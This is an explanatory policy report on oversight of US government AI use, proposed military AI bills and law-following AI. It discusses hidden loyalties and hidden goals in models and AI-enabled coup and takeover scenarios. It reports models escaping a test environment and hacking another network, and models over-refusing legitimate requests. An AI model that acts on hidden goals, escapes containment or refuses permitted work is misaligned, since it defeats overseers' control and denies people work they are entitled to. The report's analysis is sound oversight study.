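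The Pentagon had disclosed no error rates for GenAI.mil as of June, so parts of this failure are already visible. A committee should worry if briefings contain conclusions but no error rates, or if officials cannot reproduce a result when members ask.

### Use hidden from overseers

An agency could also conceal that it was using a model at all. The surveillance programs that began in 2001 stayed secret for years even though many people knew about them. AI could make a similar program easier to hide by reducing the number of people who need to know about it.

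An illegal program with far fewer staff would probably be much harder to discover. If each person who knew about the program had a 0.1% chance of reporting it in any year, regardless of what the others did, the chance that at least one of 1,000 people would report it within a year would be about 63%. With ten people, it would be about 1%. These figures are only illustrative, because the 0.1% is assumed and real employees influence one another.

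No one has shown that a US agency has hidden a frontier model in this way. The known cases are less serious. The Small Business Administration left a fraud pilot out of its inventory, and the FBI had a search tool that nobody audited, but neither case proves intent to conceal.

With fewer potential whistleblowers, overseers would have to depend more on physical and financial evidence. They could look for computing bills that do not match any declared project, purchases of data with no stated use, or an office whose output triples while its staff shrinks. The access logs that the White House framework reportedly requires could also help, but the public does not know whether inspectors general are allowed to read them.

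### Use against overseers, opponents or elections

In the worst case, officials would use a model against the people who might stop them. They could have it search government files for damaging information about a senator or a judge, work out who had spoken to an inspector general, or choose which opposition groups to investigate before an election. Officials could already do all of this without AI, but it took more time and people.

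US agencies have targeted their overseers before. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly accessed computer files belonging to Senate staff who were investigating the agency's interrogation program. The FBI has also improperly searched for information on donors to a congressional campaign. No public evidence shows that a US agency has used a frontier model against overseers, opponents or an election.

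NSPM-11 forbids using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, but the commanders and agency heads responsible for enforcing that ban could be the people who order the violations.

Officials might give themselves away by knowing what a committee had discussed in private. Investigations or leaks might repeatedly follow criticism of the agency, or searches might concentrate on contested districts shortly before a vote. All of these could have innocent explanations. An investigator would need the search logs to rule them out, but by then the officials under suspicion might control access to the logs.

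### Why illegal orders have needed cooperation

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, describes an extreme form of this last failure. It argues that AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as strategy, hacking and weapons design could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy. The report makes no claim about how many leaders would attempt a coup.

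The argument is that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order, resign or alert others. If AI systems could do these people's work, a leader would no longer need their consent. As examples of refusal, Davidson and colleagues cite soldiers who would not take part in coups and the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the two most senior officials in the Justice Department refused to fire the prosecutor investigating President Nixon.

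Refusal alone does not always stop an order. In 1973, Robert Bork, the Justice Department's third-ranking official, fired the Watergate special prosecutor after the two officials above him refused Nixon's order to do so. Their refusals still mattered because the public learned of them, and the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor. An AI model built to refuse unlawful orders might do so without anyone else finding out.

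The cancellation of the humanities grants is a small documented example of officials using AI to get around reluctant staff. Two DOGE employees could have ChatGPT write reasons for canceling grants instead of persuading the agency's experts. But AI may not have been essential, since they also canceled hundreds of grants that weren't labeled "DEI".

### AI workers loyal to one leader

Davidson and colleagues first consider AI systems that openly obey one leader. They do not expect this by default, because a government would face pressure to make its AI follow the law. But leaders have an obvious interest in loyal systems and may obtain them during a war or another crisis. It is also hard to specify in advance what a system should do when laws, orders and ethical norms conflict. In one of their scenarios, an army buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without clear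 guidance on which comes first.

There is no public sign that anyone has trained a US government system to put one person above the law. Suppliers still do most of the training, and NSPM-11 requires national security AI to operate within the law. The memorandum also calls for AI that is "steerable", meaning that the government can shape its internal behavior to pursue given objectives. An army has good reasons to want that, since an unpredictable weapon endangers everyone near it. But the published text does not specify what a system should do if the chain of command gives an unlawful order.

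Suppliers also have less reason to build in refusals than they did a year ago, because the D.C. Circuit treated refusals Anthropic had trained into Claude as part of a national security risk. This makes the premise somewhat more plausible than when Forethought published the report, though a model that refuses some military tasks is still far from one that would help with a coup.

### Hidden loyalties

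A system could also appear to serve the government while secretly working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think company executives are the most likely to arrange this, in which case the agency would be a victim. An executive could have AI systems build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors until the military used one of them.

Researchers have shown in experiments that a model can hide a goal until it has a chance to act on it. However, Davidson and colleagues conceded in 2025 that such deception was basic and easy to discover. They also thought it would be very difficult at the time to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, because too many people would be involved. That protection would weaken if AI took over most of a company's research.

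The Justice Department raised a similar concern about Claude in court but conceded that the model was no riskier than its competitors. A hidden loyalty in a deployed model is still conjecture, but overseers would have trouble ruling it out. A model could pass every ordinary test and misbehave only in rare circumstances, and auditors may lack access to its training data or inner workings.

### Exclusive access

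The third premise is that a few people could have much stronger AI than anyone else. The report estimates that by 2030 the largest AI company might have computers that perform about 10²³ operations a second. Nobody knows how much computation the human brain does, but estimates range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a human-level system.

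Davidson and colleagues expect access to frontier AI to narrow. Rising costs may leave fewer companies at the frontier, and leaders within each company may keep the strongest models for themselves on security grounds.

So far there is little sign that the number of leading developers is shrinking. The Pentagon has agreements with eight companies, including several that build frontier models, and open models follow within months. Davidson and colleagues also acknowledged that, in one dataset of the most expensive models, four groups built those from 2000 to 2020, while more than twenty built the later ones.

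There is better evidence that access is narrowing in other ways. For part of June, the government decided who could use Mythos 5, and its framework gives officials and chosen partners a short period of early access before models are supposed to reach the public. This is far less than the exclusive control the report describes, but it shows that officials can restrict a model on security grounds with little explanation.

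The danger of a short lead depends mostly on how fast AI improves. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, once AI can do all AI research, the next four months would bring as much progress as the previous three years. In that case, an overseer three months behind would face a system far more capable than its own. If progress stays closer to its current pace, open models should let overseers catch up before a lead becomes decisive. The 40% is one researcher's forecast, and nobody can test it until AI research is fully automated.

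### Reasons for doubt

Agencies have usually had less capable AI than the public. NSPM-11 orders them to close "the capability gap" between commercial models and those available to national security staff, which Small Wars Journal reads as a tacit admission that classification and slow purchasing have held them back. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* adds that shortages of classified computing power delay or end projects. This lag is a strong reason to doubt that a secret AI program far beyond the public frontier already exists. It is weaker evidence that none will emerge in the next few years, because GenAI.mil spread quickly once it opened and a small unit could move much faster than the rest of its department.

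Competition between suppliers also helps, particularly against hidden loyalties, because an agency can compare one company's model with another's. Davidson and colleagues recommend that militaries buy from several providers. But competition does little to stop an agency from misusing the models. If one supplier refuses an official's request, the official can try another, as the Pentagon did when it turned from Anthropic to OpenAI.

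People are also still hard to replace in running data centers, maintaining weapons and carrying out arrests. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the government as dependent on a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate". Suppliers' engineers could therefore refuse to help with an obvious abuse. NSPM-11 would weaken that check by seeking to stop companies from disabling systems that troops rely on. The rule protects soldiers from a supplier that withdraws during a battle, but it would also make it harder for suppliers to cut off officials who were breaking the law.

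A plotter would have to trust the AI as well. One commenter in *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that a person who used AI to seize power could not easily keep people around to control the AI, which might then take power for itself. According to the five senators, OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into another company's network without instruction. Such incidents might discourage a careful plotter but would do little to stop a reckless one, and the outcome could be even worse than an ordinary coup.

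Fear of abuse could also leave the government weaker than its rivals. NSPM-11 contends that competitors already use military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. American restrictions can also help Chinese developers. The senators wrote that the company hacked by OpenAI's models had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too many of its requests. An agency without strong models of its own might be unable to defend its networks or detect someone else using AI to interfere in an election.

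Small Wars Journal notes that faster adoption and accountability "have historically traded off against each other". The size of the tradeoff depends on the safeguard. Requiring an outside test before every new use could delay agencies by months, but letting the intelligence committees read the framework, or an inspector general read the access logs, would not delay any reviews.

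## Proposed laws and technical limits on agency use

Congress could write safeguards into law instead of leaving them to the White House and the agencies. In 2026 several members proposed limits on military AI, largely in response to the Anthropic dispute and the Pentagon's agreements for classified networks. Legal scholars have also suggested building models that refuse clearly illegal orders and giving overseers their own AI tools and technical staff.

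### What the Gillibrand bill would require

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on June 2. It covers only the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA but not the FBI, the CIA or any civilian agency.

Most of the bill's safeguards apply to "high-consequence" uses. The Secretary of Defense could add to the category, but it must include:

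- choosing nuclear targets, or launching or detonating a nuclear weapon
- supporting lethal targeting, including by combining intelligence or recommending targets
- cyber operations likely to have effects outside the department's own systems
- autonomous weapons, including those a person supervises
- analyzing information about individual Americans inside the United States

The item on targeting would close a gap in the Pentagon's current directive by covering models that only recommend targets. It would also leave officials less room to argue over how a use is classified than OMB's rules do, because it would apply when AI supports a targeting decision, while OMB's rules require the AI to be a principal basis for the decision.

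The bill would require an Under Secretary, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or someone more senior to approve each high-consequence use in writing. Before that, the Pentagon would have to test the system under realistic conditions, complete a legal review, document its known limits, and give operators a way to override it. It would also need a fallback plan, training, continuous monitoring, and logs good enough for a later investigation. Much of this resembles OMB's minimum practices, but OMB does not require logs. The bill leaves the department some discretion by requiring these things only "as appropriate to the application".

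The Pentagon would have to notify the armed services committees at least 15 days before the first deployment, and give them a summary of the tests and the names of the people accountable. In extraordinary circumstances, it could instead notify them up to 48 hours afterwards. The notice would cover a category of use rather than each system, so if the Pentagon had already told the committees that it used AI to recommend targets, it might not have to tell them when it switched to a different model.

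### Incident reports from suppliers

The bill would also add a reporting clause to contracts for frontier models. A supplier would have 72 hours to report a stolen model, a foreign attempt to gain access, or tampering with training data. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior, such as deception or unauthorized actions, that it had not already disclosed. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. The committees should therefore hear of a theft within 10 days of its discovery and of a deceptive model within 14.

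At present, a committee may learn of such an incident only from the press. But the clause covers only attacks on a model and faults in it, not unlawful use by the Pentagon. A supplier that discovered the Pentagon was unlawfully using its model to track Americans would have no duty under the clause to report it.

### The bans and their exceptions

The Pentagon could not use AI to choose nuclear targets or launch a nuclear weapon. It also could not use AI on information about a US person in the United States to track her, map her contacts, give her a threat score, or put her on a watchlist. There would be exceptions for defending military networks, responding to a specific and credible threat to military personnel or facilities, and cases where the person consents.

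This surveillance ban goes well beyond current law because it restricts analysis as well as collection. It would still not cover some of what the NSA might do with the American engineer's email in the earlier example. The ban depends on the purpose of the analysis, so it would not apply to an analyst who asks about the Turkish supplier's contacts in order to investigate the supplier. It would probably apply once the analyst asked the model to map the engineer's own contacts. A separate clause on purchased data applies only if the "primary purpose" is to get around legal protections, which would be hard to prove.

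The bill also bans autonomous weapons, with exceptions for some defensive and non-lethal systems. A ship could still use a supervised system to shoot down incoming missiles, but the Pentagon could not field drones that find and attack enemy tanks on their own. To field such drones, it would have to ask Congress to pass a joint resolution naming the system and its mission. A committee could hold the resolution for no more than 20 days before it moved forward automatically, and the Senate could debate it for no more than 10 hours. The approval would expire after three years.

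This is the bill's strongest means of changing what the Pentagon does. The notices would help Congress learn of a use, and the test summaries and logs would help it understand that use, although the bill does not give committees the logs themselves.

### Objections from both directions

In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*, Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, objects that an Under Secretary such as Emil Michael could approve high-consequence uses under the bill. Michael would be reviewing tools that he wants people to adopt. González also asks what the penalties would be for breaking the rules, and the bill does not specify any.

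Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March, would let the Secretary of Defense waive its limits on autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told Responsible Statecraft that a vote in Congress is better than a waiver when civilians' lives are at stake. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association considers the exceptions in both bills strict but concedes that a determined Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress".

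By contrast, the President told the Pentagon in his June memorandum, NSPM-11, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Small Wars Journal. The bill would take up the department's time for testing and senior officials' attention, and a war could begin before Congress voted on a weapon. The 15-day notice is a much smaller burden, especially with an emergency exception.

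### What the fiscal 2026 act already requires

Gillibrand's bill has little chance of passing by itself. Most military AI law comes through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill that Congress almost always passes. The fiscal 2026 act contains nearly two dozen AI provisions. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) examines the most important ones.

| Provision | What it requires | How far it binds |
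|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Senior officials plan for much more advanced AI and report to Congress by January 31, 2027 | Requires a policy and a report, but does not limit any use |
| Model assessment | A standard framework by June 2027 and assessments of major systems by January 2028 | The Pentagon must assess systems, but Congress set no passing score |
| Security standards | Rules against tampering, theft and insider threats | Binding on contractors once the Pentagon puts them into its purchasing rules |
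| Test environments | A task force to give staff safe places to try AI | Mainly promotes adoption |
| Autonomous weapons waivers | Written notice to the defense committees within 30 days of a waiver | Requires a report but does not restrict waivers |

The act's clearest prohibition is on foreign products, such as those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. For American models, it mostly requires the Pentagon to write its own standards.

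The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the steering committee. It must study artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and propose ways to keep people in control of decisions and prevent misuse. But it has no staff or budget of its own and only has to meet once every three months. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the busy officials in charge may hand the work to subordinates who write a report just to satisfy Congress. The Pentagon had to set up the committee by April 1, 2026, but by the end of June no public document showed that it had. The Pentagon did not have to tell Congress, although Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had asked for a briefing in March.

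The assessment rule is more useful because it could produce test results for GenAI.mil. But it covers only systems with at least 500 users a year and excludes those still in research or testing. A few dozen officers using an unreleased model to plan operations could fall outside it, even though researchers worry about power grabs by small groups with unusually capable models.

When the Pentagon gives notice of a waiver, it must state how long it expects the waiver to last, but it does not have to send another notice if it extends the waiver. Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring an update for extensions.

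### What the fiscal 2027 drafts contain

Congress had apparently not finished the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act by early December 2026, so its AI provisions were still proposals. The House passed its version 216–212 on July 22. The Senate's version failed to reach the floor on a 50–46 vote, and by September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a compromise, according to POGO, a government watchdog group. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's draft. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include limits. A late compromise would not be unusual, since negotiators released theirs on December 7 in 2025, according to DefenseScoop's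 *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025).

The Senate committee's draft would impose more specific limits, writing much of the autonomous weapons directive into law so that the Pentagon could no longer weaken those parts by itself. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and the department would keep a database of failures and near misses, Liang reports. She adds that the draft puts the Pentagon's operational testing office in charge of checking these systems, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

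The draft FY2027 defense bill includes some of Gillibrand's proposals. *Gillibrand Highlights Wins In FY2027 Defense Bill* (2026), a release from her office, lists a ban on using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, limits on domestic surveillance, and notice of attempts to steal or compromise models. The draft omits her proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, and its surveillance limits are less specific than hers.

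The draft largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill bars AI from tracking or profiling people in the United States without a warrant, but makes an exception for activities "in accordance with applicable provisions of law". If agencies may lawfully buy location data without a warrant, this exception could let them keep using AI to analyze it. The bill also exempts autonomous systems that "are not weapon systems". The Pentagon might argue that this exemption covers a model that only recommends targets, even though other parts of the bill apply to AI more generally.

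Courts might strike down another exception in the Coons-Reed bill, which would let the Pentagon use some weapons without continuous human monitoring unless a congressional defense committee objected within 30 days. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that one chamber of Congress cannot by itself overturn an executive decision. A single committee would have an even weaker claim to that power. Gillibrand's joint resolution avoids the problem because both chambers must pass it and the President must sign it.

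The House bill leaves more to the Pentagon, which would decide most of the rules. It would give the department a year to update its weapons policy and require procedures to identify the commanders responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. An amendment extends the update to AI that would "materially influence" decisions about force, including which targets to develop, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. That wording covers target recommendations fairly clearly.

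If the Senate draft became law, its nuclear launch ban would bind the Pentagon immediately. Its ban on lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment" would also be binding, but officials would still have to decide what levels are appropriate. The House version would mainly require officials to write policy.

Much of the opposition to the defense bill has little to do with AI. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that Senate Democrats blocked the bill over the war with Iran, and that the House attached stricter voter identification rules that have stalled in the Senate. Gillibrand and Senator Mark Kelly voted against a committee bill that contained their own AI provisions. The annual defense act may be the best route for AI limits, but disputes over other issues can cause those limits to fail.

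Two other proposals would set specific requirements for human review of targets. A bill from two House Democrats and a Republican would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a "five-second rule" to keep operators from rubber-stamping a machine's choice, Axios reported in April. At five seconds each, an officer could still approve 50 targets in just over four minutes. Checking a non-AI source would probably catch more errors, but finding one for every target could slow an attack considerably.

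### Models that refuse illegal orders

All of these laws depend on people following them. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors propose building AI agents to obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. An agent would serve its user but refuse to break the law for them. If a leader replaced officials reluctant to break the law with AI, this could restore some of the protection those officials had provided.

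Older proposals for law-abiding software called for translating legal rules into computer code, which works poorly for words such as "reasonable". O'Keefe and co-authors point out that current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language. They also propose giving AI agents legal duties, without necessarily giving them the rights of a person.

If an official told an AI agent to break into the email of a senator investigating the agency, the AI agent should clearly refuse. But if the official asked it to analyze location data the agency had bought from a broker without a warrant, whether it refused would depend on whose interpretation of the law it had learned.

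The Justice Department could decide how a law-following model should interpret the law, since agencies normally follow its Office of Legal Counsel. But the office's lawyers sometimes read the law in the executive's favor, as they did in 2015 when they narrowed inspectors general's access to records. If the model's supplier decided instead, the Pentagon would have the same objection it had to Anthropic's limits. Courts are more independent, but they rule slowly. A law-following model in 2010 would probably have helped run the NSA's bulk phone-records program, because FISA Court judges kept approving it.

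It would make sense for a model to refuse only clearly illegal orders. Military law is similar. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, service members may infer that an order is lawful, and they disobey it at their own risk unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. For a disputed request, the model could require approval from a named government lawyer and record it. A person would then make the decision, and an inspector general could check the record.

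Officers have good reasons to dislike software that refuses commands, since the commander is responsible for the mission whether or not the software complies. A commander can question a soldier who refuses, and a court-martial can later decide who was right. A model may refuse because it lacks a classified fact, and there may be no time to correct it. An enemy could also trigger a refusal by planting false information that makes a military site look like a hospital.

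Even a fairly accurate model could wrongly refuse many lawful requests. Suppose military staff made 500,000 requests in a day, 50 of them clearly illegal, and the model judged 99% of each kind correctly. It would refuse about 50 illegal requests and about 5,000 lawful ones, so only about one refusal in 100 would be correct. A much higher threshold for refusal would reduce the number of wrong refusals but let some illegal requests through.

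Training models to refuse mainly addresses the last of the three questions for each case, because a refusal can stop a use before an overseer knows about it. Overseers learn from refusals only if they are reported to someone outside the chain of command. Without that reporting, an official could rephrase the request, split it into smaller tasks or switch to another model. Suppliers may also hesitate to train models to refuse after the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic. Congress could require models to refuse to help with specified crimes, so that suppliers would not have to choose between their safeguards and their contracts.

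### AI and technical staff for the overseers

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, a February 2026 article, is more optimistic about AI in government. It describes a "capability-accountability trap" in which agencies need more technical expertise to handle harder problems, but that expertise makes them more difficult for judges and members of Congress to understand. Lawmakers and courts have responded by adding procedures, which slow agencies down without necessarily showing whether their decisions are sound.

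The article argues that AI could ease this problem by explaining technical material in ordinary language, finding the assumptions that matter most, and helping outsiders check an agency's reasoning. It proposes three changes to administrative law:

- **A dossier for each AI system.** The agency would document the model's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, and include this in the record that a court reviews.
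- **A trigger for new review.** A significant change to the model would require the agency to go through a new process.
- **Deference to audits.** Judges would give more weight to decisions from agencies that had tested their AI in ways others could check.

The first two changes would address problems in earlier cases. A court would not have to wait for discovery, as McMahon did, to learn that an agency had used ChatGPT, and an auditor would know which version had made a decision. Deferring to audits is riskier because, if an agency chose its own tests and auditors, a judge might be trusting the same kind of self-assessment that critics dislike in OMB's rules.

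Overseers could also use AI to examine far more decisions than they do now. In the earlier scenario, a model misread the same form in 2,500 of 500,000 benefit claims. An auditor could use a second model to reread every claim instead of sampling 300, which would cost about $29,000 at the prices and file lengths used in the surveillance example. If the second model caught all 2,500 errors and mistakenly flagged 1% of the other claims, she would have nearly 7,500 to consider, but a third of them would involve the same form. She could then check a sample by hand.

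The second model should come from a different supplier, because two copies of the same model may make the same mistake. The agency would also have to let the auditor see the files. AI would not have helped VA's inspectors find notes that nobody had tagged, and it cannot recover a deleted prompt. Rules on logs and records would therefore make the overseers' tools much more useful.

Congress once had its own technical agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, with about 140 staff and a budget of roughly $20 million a year. The new Republican majority closed it in 1995 to save money, and some members considered its work slow or duplicative. GAO set up a science and technology team in 2019 that does some similar work. A small AI unit there could write questions for committees, repeat agencies' tests and advise on contract terms. The FISA Court can already appoint outside technical experts,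 and ordinary judges can appoint expert witnesses.

Even with generous salaries, such a unit would cost very little compared with the Pentagon's budget of over $1 trillion. Cleared staff and secure computers would add to the cost, and the auditors might need the agency's permission to connect their tools to its networks. Agencies could object that more access creates more opportunities for leaks and exposes private deliberations, while suppliers would want to protect details of their models.

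This remedy would mostly help overseers understand how an agency uses AI, though a search of spending and computing records might also reveal uses the agency had not reported. It would not give GAO the power to stop a use. It also would not have helped much when DOGE refused to answer GAO's questions, because the auditors lacked documents as well as expertise.
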